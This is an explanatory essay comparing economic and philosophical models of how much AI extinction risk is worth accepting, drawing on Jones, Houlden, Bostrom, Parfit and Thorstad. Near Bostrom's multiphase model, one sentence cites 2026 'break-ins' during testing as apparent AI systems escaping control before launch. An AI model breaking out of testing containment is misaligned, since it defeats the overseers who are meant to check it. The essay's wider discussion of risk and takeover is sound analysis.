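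If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner stops at once in all three cases. The same is true for any yearly risk above one sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7 percent.

Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up," but actual estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade works out to at least 1 percent a year. Alex Turner's estimate of one in three over ten years is about 4 percent a year, and at that risk the planner would start only if AI brought growth of more than 24 percent a year.

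### Why infinite wealth is a modest prize

With risk aversion of 2, the utility function that fits Jones's figures is 7 − 1/c. An average American today (c = 1) scores 6. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. The score can't exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would remove all 6 points. With risk aversion of 3, the ceiling is 6.5, and infinite wealth would add only a twelfth.

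Because of this ceiling, faster growth also barely raises the risk the planner accepts. Tom Houlden (2024), in an extension of *‘The AI Dilemma’*, considers AI that brings 30 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The planner runs it until a year of life is worth 30 times a year's consumption. With risk aversion of 2, tripling growth from 10 to 30 percent raises the accepted risk only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. With logarithmic utility, however, the planner would run the AI for 80 years and accept a 55 percent chance of extinction, and everyone would be about 26 billion times richer if humanity survived.

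In Jones's second model, the planner can no longer turn AI off and must either adopt it permanently or never adopt it. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year. The next table gives the highest risk the planner would accept, where a value of 1.01 approximates logarithmic utility.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite wealth, mortality halved |
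|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A planner choosing between today's living standards forever, worth 6, and infinite wealth, worth 7, would accept an extinction risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the limit falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

With exactly logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. They estimate those values from how people save, work and invest, so the values describe ordinary changes in income. Nobody has data on what a thousandfold increase is worth.

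The best objection to the ceiling is that new inventions may raise it, a point Houlden credits to the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone, so unlimited money buys a better life now than it did then. If AI keeps inventing things worth having, a ceiling based on today's goods is too low, and so are the accepted risks in the bottom two rows. But the objection is persuasive largely because of medicine, which Jones treats separately.

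### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that can raise growth to 10 percent might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The accepted extinction risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with risk aversion of 3.

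Longer lives account for most of the jump in acceptable risk. Jones discounts future wellbeing at 1 percent a year plus the death rate. Without AI, the death rate is 1 percent, so the total is 2 percent and one unit of wellbeing per year is worth 1/0.02, or 50. With AI, the death rate falls to 0.5 percent, so the total is 1.5 percent and the same wellbeing is worth about 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer lives alone justify a 25 percent risk of extinction. Greater wealth adds the remaining few points. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

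The AI safety leaders who gave estimates in February 2026 had a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment. A planner who shared that estimate, and considered disempowerment as bad as death, would refuse the gamble for wealth alone, where the highest acceptable risk is 5 percent, but accept it for wealth and long life, where it is 29 percent.

However, the higher figure depends on mortality staying at 1 percent forever without AI. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate after 50 years, the extinction risk that longevity justifies would drop from 25 percent to about 16 percent. It would drop further if narrow AI tools could find many of the cures. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also relies mainly on life expectancy to measure what people alive today stand to gain.

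Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the accepted risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points in the case with infinite wealth and risk aversion of 2. Without longer lives, the accepted risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because the planner now places more value on the future that extinction would destroy, and it approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. With longer lives, the accepted risk rises from 30 to 91 percent.

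The 91 percent figure is hard to take seriously as advice because Jones holds the birth rate fixed. A lower death rate then makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts all the extra people. The effective discount rate falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future eleven times as valuable. Jones also tries a version with a constant number of births and no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a 50 percent risk. That is still very high, but the drop from 91 percent shows how much the result depends on an assumption about population growth that has little to do with AI.

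### Why poor people may accept more risk

Because the value of a year of life rises with consumption, people at different incomes should disagree about the same AI. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 percent, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would start the AI at any yearly extinction risk below 4 percent. Someone with twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption and would refuse at any risk above 0.8 percent. Poorer people put a lower value on a year of life because they need money more, not because they care less about staying alive. As Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, "Getting an extra thousand dollars is really valuable when you're poor."

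Most of the world's people consume less than half as much as Americans do, so this could be a strong argument for building AI quickly, but only if the money reaches them. In Jones's model everybody's consumption grows at the same rate, whereas people could lose their jobs to AI while the profits go to its owners.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers ordinary households, which can't buy the founders' stakes or early shares in AI companies that would protect them if AI replaced their work. These households may rationally want to block AI even if the winners gain enough to compensate every loser, because nothing guarantees that the winners will pay. A poor person who expects to be among the losers has no reason to accept any extinction risk.

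### How well the assumptions hold up

In the simple model, the only way to get richer is to run the AI. Houlden adds 2 percent growth during the years without it and spreads the extinction risk over time instead of imposing it all at once. In the near-logarithmic case, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner now runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. With risk aversion of 2 or 3 and the same 4 percent discount rate, the planner doesn't run it at all. Running the AI is less attractive in this version because it adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future in which people would have grown richer without it.

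Jones acknowledges that his model also omits the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, when AI would bring 30 percent growth. The pause is worthwhile only if risk aversion is low and the planner either discounts the future little or gets the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. When it does harm, it lowers that value by about 0.4 percent, so a planner unsure which case applied might well choose to pause.

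Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which would cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 and 0.27 percent, but in many cases they recommended no pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly settled on local optima, choices that beat only the nearby alternatives. A pause of a few months can be worse than none even when a pause of several years is better than both, so a program that checks only small changes will miss the longer pause. The corrected code recommends pauses in cases where the original did not, which makes the argument for waiting stronger than it first appeared. That argument still depends on safety research making real progress during the pause.

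The assumption of a constant yearly risk is also weak. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the danger rises with AI's abilities and falls with safety research. The assumption that AI can be shut off is just as doubtful, because after running AI for 4.5 years, a planner may be unable to remove every copy while keeping the wealth. In the other direction, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that models of this kind treat standing still as perfectly safe, although dangerous technologies already exist.

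Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question as Jones and get a much stricter answer. With risk aversion of 1.5, a 3 percent discount rate and AI that brings 30 percent growth, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If the danger keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never builds the AI. With logarithmic utility the same planner would accept an immediate risk of 45 percent.

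The 0.28 percent is probably too strict. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A person that rich already has more than 99 percent of the wellbeing money can buy. In Jones's terms, a year of life would be worth over 400 years of consumption, far more than the six years estimated from people's actual choices. Jones's figure is better supported, though the evidence comes from small risks to individuals.

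There is also no single planner. Jones points out in the SIEPR interview that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Even if they don't, competition can increase the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, the companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

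*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers who would both be ruined if either one's AI caused a disaster. Each considers only its own ruin when deciding whether to deploy, so each will deploy for a smaller prize than a planner who considered both would. The gap would be far wider if the planner also considered the billions of people who own no part of either company.

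Finally, Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person faces the same 10 percent chance of dying either way, but only extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild. Jones accepts that many people see an important difference between the two, and that accounting for it could lower the acceptable risk.

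## Would people alive today gain from building superintelligence soon?

Jones's planner accepted far more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. Nick Bostrom's case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a February 2026 working paper, depends mainly on longer lives. He calculates that people alive today could expect to live much longer if someone built superintelligence fairly soon, even at a substantial risk of killing everyone. The result depends on AI greatly slowing or ending aging, and he leaves future generations out of the calculation.

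### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Roman Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is perfectly safe. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. The patient might die on the operating table. Without surgery, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but the patient will probably die within months. A successful operation would give the patient many more years in better health.

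The heart disease stands for ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades.

The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction implies an expected death toll about equal to the number of people who die every six months at today's rate. If superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die in those six months, delaying it by six months saves lives on balance only if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.38 percentage points.

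Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is good or bad only for people who exist or will exist anyway. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as alien civilizations and the possibility that the world is a simulation.

### Now or never

In Bostrom's first model, a planner either launches superintelligence today or never does. The average person has about 40 years left without it, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence is launched, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would still have fatal accidents but would live another 1,400 years on average.

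If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

At a 90 percent risk, for example, the average is 140 years, three and a half times what people have now, even though everybody dies at once in nine cases out of ten.

The limit rises further if life after the launch is better, for example if each year is worth two of today's. The table also includes a much more modest case, in which AI adds 20 years to the average life.

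| Remaining life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as today | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The lowest of these limits, one third, is still slightly above the 29 percent that Jones's planner accepted for wealth and long life together. But a choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting, and a patient can usually postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it.

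### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model lets the planner choose a launch date while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. It uses four quantities:

m₀ = 1/40, the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence

m₁ = 1/1,400, the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch

p = the chance that launching now would kill everyone

r = the rate at which research lowers p

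If the launch happens after t years, average remaining life is

(1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p)/m₁

The first term is the years of life people get before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years.

Suppose the planner considers waiting slightly longer. Each person has a yearly chance m₀ of dying first, which costs them the long life they would have had if the launch succeeded. The expected loss is m₀ × (1 − p), measured in long lives. Research meanwhile lowers the risk, a gain of r × p. People also get to live through the wait, and a year of ordinary life is worth 1/1,400 of a long life, which is m₁. The planner should stop waiting when the loss equals the two gains:

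m₀ × (1 − p) = r × p + m₁

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Take a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, so that it is 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. As a continuous rate, r is 0.105. At first, waiting lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points a year and costs only 1.25 points in ordinary deaths, so the planner waits. The two sides balance when

p = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) = about 18.6%

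The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the same 9.4 years for this case.

Launching immediately, with a 50 percent risk of extinction, would give people alive today 700 years on average. Waiting 9.4 years would raise that average to about 910. Waiting 30 years would reduce the risk to 2 percent, but the average would be only about 670 years because more than half of today's people would die during the wait. Judged by average lifespan, launching today is therefore slightly better than waiting 30 years.

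The next table gives the best waiting times for other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The planner launches early if research is either very slow or very fast. If research lowers a 50 percent risk by only 1 percent a year, a year of waiting gains half a percentage point but loses more than one, so the planner launches at once. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it is soon low enough to launch. The planner waits longest at rates in between, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but still takes a long time.

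The formula reproduces all of Bostrom's published waiting times except one, which looks like a misprint. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, he lists 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 percent risk, but the formula gives about 31.

### What moves the date

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, while an expected 40 years are worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. In the now-or-never model, this alone lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 44 percent.

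Bostrom then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and finally adds risk aversion, which here means that extra years count for less as a life gets longer. The table uses the case above, in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
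| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

The prospect of better lives after the launch shortens the wait only up to a point. Even if those lives were infinitely good, people would first have to survive the launch, so with these numbers the planner would still wait whenever the risk was above 34 percent.

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good later life is. When later life is longer but no better, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. When later life is twice as good, the same change shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

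Bostrom assumes fairly mild risk aversion, based on studies of how people value years of life. Someone with these preferences would turn down a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, but would accept the gamble if the chance of death were 39 percent. Those studies asked about ordinary lifespans, and there is little reason to trust them for lifespans of several centuries.

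The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with cancer may not live another nine years, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them would die before the odds improved. Bostrom therefore argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should want an earlier launch. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Like Jones's argument about poor people, this one works only if they share in the gains.

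On one common view of aging, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. This view leads to the opposite conclusion, that the planner should wait considerably longer, because the old have already had what matters and the young could lose it.

Bostrom rejects the full cup because he thinks it rests on confusing old age with the frailty and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that anyone would value their 900th year as highly as their 50th.

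### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up sharply once AGI exists, rather than progress steadily. Before then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Afterward, they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research. Progress slows again once they have solved the easiest problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away. Research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives, at a rate of 70 percent a year for the next three and a half months, and by 25 percent over the year after that. The rate then returns to 5 percent a year and later drops to 2 percent.

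If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to 39 percent by the time AGI arrives. A pause of 1.3 years then lowers it to 20 percent, so the pause removes more risk than the five years before it. The planner launches at that point because another year would lower the risk by only one percentage point while adding about two points in ordinary deaths.

Bostrom then lets the planner speed up the arrival of AGI. With the same 50 percent starting risk, the planner skips the five years before AGI, pauses for 1.3 years and launches when the risk has fallen to 26 percent. Launching five years sooner adds 6 percentage points of extinction risk. At a starting risk of 80 percent, however, the planner doesn't speed up at all, and pauses for 2.2 years after AGI arrives. Bostrom's general advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning to develop AGI quickly and then move slowly before launching it.

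The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is at the time. Bostrom suspects that systems close to AGI are more likely to raise the death rate than to lower it quickly. They could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, while clinical trials would delay new medicines. If AGI were available today with a 20 percent risk, doubling the death rate would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months.

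In another version, the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time they lower the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so a very dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly, but test results for a system with a 10 percent risk look much like those for one with a 20 percent risk.

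If AGI is already available, the tests raise the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a scenario with faster research, the tests shorten the wait by two years. In both cases the planner does better than with a fixed launch date, provided that a failed test actually delays the launch.

Bostrom chose the rates of progress in these scenarios as illustrations, and nobody has measured them. Without a burst of progress after AGI arrived, there would be much less reason to hurry toward it. The multiphase model also assumes that only a launch can cause the catastrophe, so researchers can safely study the finished system before then. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, which is a reason to doubt this.

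### The cost of waiting is probably lower

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. His models use a death rate of 2.5 percent, which would mean about 560,000 deaths a day. The rates differ because he assumes people die at a constant rate that gives them an average of 40 remaining years, whereas most people alive today will live well past the next decade.

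Using a death rate of 0.76 percent in the stopping formula lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent. The correct wait lies somewhere between the two, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. Waiting still stops being worthwhile at some point, but later than Bostrom's main results suggest.

The wait also depends on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20 years on average, the planner in the worked case would again wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6 percent.

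Bostrom could reply that life extension doesn't have to be certain. Suppose a successful launch has a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60. The average is 194 years, and the now-or-never limit is still 79 percent. A 3 percent discount rate lowers that limit to 19 percent. A small chance of a very long life can justify a very high risk only if people value distant years about as much as near ones.

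A commenter in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that death may not be the worst result, because a few powerful people could control an obedient AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation includes only the chance of extinction. He notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, and infers that the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction, perhaps as high as 100 percent. That follows only if the survivors' lives would be good enough. If their lives would be worse than death, the acceptable risk falls.

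### Other ways to save the dying

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would like humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they accept that a delay would lead to more deaths if superintelligence were safe. But they think rushing would kill the sick and dying people it was meant to save, along with everyone else.

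Yudkowsky and Soares recommend three alternatives for people who are dying now: continuing ordinary medical research, using narrow AI to speed it up, and preserving people's brains after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Promising approaches in medical research include gene therapy and cancer vaccines. On brain preservation, they argue that any AI able to offer immortality could almost certainly restore a well-preserved brain.

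The charge of a false dichotomy is fair against Bostrom's first model but not against his later ones, which are all about how long to wait. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the size of the risk. With a starting risk of 99 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model is 35 years, or 97 years with a 3 percent discount rate. If research makes no progress, launching is never optimal. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism can therefore use Bostrom's method and still oppose building superintelligence for decades.

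Bostrom also agrees that other medical advances would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. If AGI were already available with a 50 percent risk, and the death rate had already fallen to 1 in 1,400, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it would be almost 15 years.

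In the forum discussion, Bostrom wrote that progress in brain preservation or longevity medicine would be a good way to make a slower timeline better for people alive today. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing preservation methods work, but pointed out that hardly anyone uses them. Longevity medicine would be easier to popularize, though technical progress has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed that progress up, which he counts as another reason to pause as late as possible.

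If brain preservation gave everyone who died during the wait a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the planner in the worked case would wait about 17 years instead of 9.4. But so few people use it today that it barely changes the average.

Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical advances are, which is the biggest gap in his treatment. He calculates how a fall in mortality would change the launch date, but his main results assume that mortality won't fall without superintelligence. That assumption could easily change the answer for a 30-year-old, who has decades to benefit from ordinary medicine.

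### What people want besides a longer life

A grandmother might gain from an early launch and still oppose it because of the danger to her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that people love their parents and grandparents too, so young people who have time to wait might accept an earlier launch for the sake of relatives who don't. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

They may well do so when the only question is how long each relative will live. But many people also want their children to have children and the world to continue after they are gone. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in the forum discussion that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out existing people's wish for the world not to end. This objection doesn't require giving moral weight to future people, because it concerns the wishes of people already alive.

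Bostrom replied that he would need to discuss this wish in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had put off and might never write. If people would give up even a tenth of their expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely, then in the worked case they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 to 6 percent.

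Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had also valued only their own survival, they should have staked everything on the slightest chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The comparison is imperfect, since a medieval alchemist had no realistic chance of ending aging and so had nothing to gain from the risk. It still shows how strange the standard is, because a generation that follows it will risk all later ones whenever doing so improves its own prospects.

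Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his overall view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethics, and that it's useful to work out the implications of one part at a time. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The commenter agreed that governments favor the living, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

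### Whether the narrow frame misleads

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticizes the paper's likely influence in *Full speed ahead!*. He counts Bostrom among the people who have most shaped his thinking about AI, and was shocked to find him mostly in favor of moving quickly. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favor a reckless policy and then say he was only exploring one perspective. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the one that counts future generations.

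Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what living people want. He guesses that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He cites no survey, but Bostrom doesn't ask people either. Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent.

His example that Bostrom's models sometimes recommend an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk of doom is less representative than it sounds. The basic timing model recommends this only when safety research makes no progress. If research lowers that risk by 10 percent a year, the model recommends waiting more than 15 years.

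Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He doesn't claim that the risk is low, that a 97 percent risk would be acceptable once everything else is considered, or that the best launch date for existing people is the best date overall. He adds that nobody can simply choose a launch date, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In the forum discussion, he wrote that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favor a much slower and more cautious pace.

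Even so, Häggström has a point about the presentation. In his conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. If surgery fails, only the patient dies. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, whereas the forum version calls this only "plausible," which fits the evidence better. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI, Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

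## Do future generations outweigh the gains from speed?

Bostrom's 2026 case for moving quickly counts only people alive today. On an impersonal view, possible future lives also count, so the loss from extinction includes every life that could have followed, as well as the eight billion people killed. If those future lives count in full, even a small cut in risk can justify a very long delay. How long depends on how many more years humanity would otherwise last, and on whether anything of value would remain after an AI had killed everyone.

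### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, even though, with today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second would kill only 82 million more.

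His reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history lasted one day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. The survivors of the first war could rebuild and carry on for the rest of that history, but the second war would leave no survivors.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would count the lost happiness of all the people who never got to live. Others care little about that total but value science, art and progress toward a just world, and they would expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. In *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, Coghlan (2014) suggests that a world without people would be poorer even if art and science have already peaked, because people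 can be wronged, and cared for, more deeply than any other creature we know of.

Parfit also predicted that most people would disagree with him. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) describes how psychologists later tested this. They surveyed 1,251 Britons, according to the British Psychological Society, and asked one group to compare no catastrophe with catastrophes that killed 80 and 100 percent of people. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between 80 and 100 percent was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent. Participants in the research still strongly agreed that humanity has a moral duty to prevent extinction, so most of them probably object to extinction mainly because of the deaths.

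### How long a delay one percentage point is worth

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers powered by those stars ran simulated minds instead, the figure would be about 10²⁹.

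Galaxies last for billions of years, so a realistic delay of years or decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future. Extinction loses nearly all of it. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

A simple example gives about the same answer. Suppose an advanced civilization could last until a billion years from now, with every year equally valuable, and the years spent waiting count for nothing. Suppose also that launching superintelligence today gives humanity a 90 percent chance of survival, and waiting d years raises that to 91 percent.

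Launch now: 0.90 × 1,000,000,000 = 900 million years

Wait: 0.91 × (1,000,000,000 − d)

The two are equal when d = 1,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.90/0.91), or about 11 million years.

On these assumptions, a one-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion. In Bostrom's 2026 model for people alive today, the same wait had to lower the risk by more than one percentage point, from a starting risk of 50 percent. The choice of whom to count therefore changes the required reduction by a factor of more than 10 million, far more than any disagreement about discount rates or risk aversion does.

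Future people could far outnumber those alive today even without space travel or simulated minds. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity survived for 10 million years at a constant population. That is about 60,000 times the number alive today. Even if each possible life counted for only a thousandth as much as a living person's, future lives would together outweigh present ones by about 60 to 1.

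Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's rule should be to minimize existential risk. That rule justifies almost any delay that makes survival more likely. It doesn't justify giving up advanced technology forever, since never building it would also lose most of the future he describes.

### Whether the unborn can lose anything

*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) discusses a third child whom its author could have had but never did. It is hard to say who missed out, because there is no such child. On a person-affecting view, the same is true of the trillions of people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, so their absence harms nobody.

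In 2003, Bostrom took seriously the view that only existing people count. On that view, he wrote, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He put that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing extinction very important but not the only thing that matters. He added that some living people might survive long enough to enjoy a far better future, which would give them a reason to want new technology sooner, and his 2026 paper develops this idea.

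The person-affecting view has an awkward consequence of its own, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations they change who is born. Suppose a risky energy policy causes a disaster that kills thousands of people several centuries from now. Those people would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living until the disaster, the risky policy left none of them worse off, and a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to object to it. By the same reasoning, it would give no reason to object to an AI policy that led to a massacre in 2300.

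Parfit was sure there was a moral objection to the risky policy but admitted he couldn't find the principle behind it. Adding up everyone's happiness explains the objection but leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes.

So both views have implications that most people reject, and Parfit's book ends without a theory that avoids them all. A person can reject both views and still think extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes philosophers who think humanity is worth conserving for its own sake, as many people think an old forest or a great painting is. This gives people a reason to prevent extinction without committing them to creating as many happy people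 as possible.

### When later centuries are dangerous too

Surviving AI is worth less if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterward. David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts the argument that AI will seek power, makes this objection in *High risk, low reward*, a 2023 paper. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same chance r of extinction:

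expected value of the future = v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people can halve the risk in this century alone. If the risk is 20 percent, halving it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival. Surviving the century is worth five centuries, this one plus an expected four more, so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 2 percent, halving it adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. The gains are equal because halving a higher risk adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future is proportionally shorter.

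This idea makes the justified delay in the earlier example far shorter. If other dangers carry a yearly extinction risk of ρ, both before and after superintelligence, the longest worthwhile wait is about 0.011/ρ years. The table again assumes that waiting cuts AI risk from 10 to 9 percent.

| Extinction risk from other causes | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 11 million years |
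| 1 in 10,000 per century | 11,000 years |
| 0.1 percent per year | 11 years |
| 20 percent per century | 5 years |

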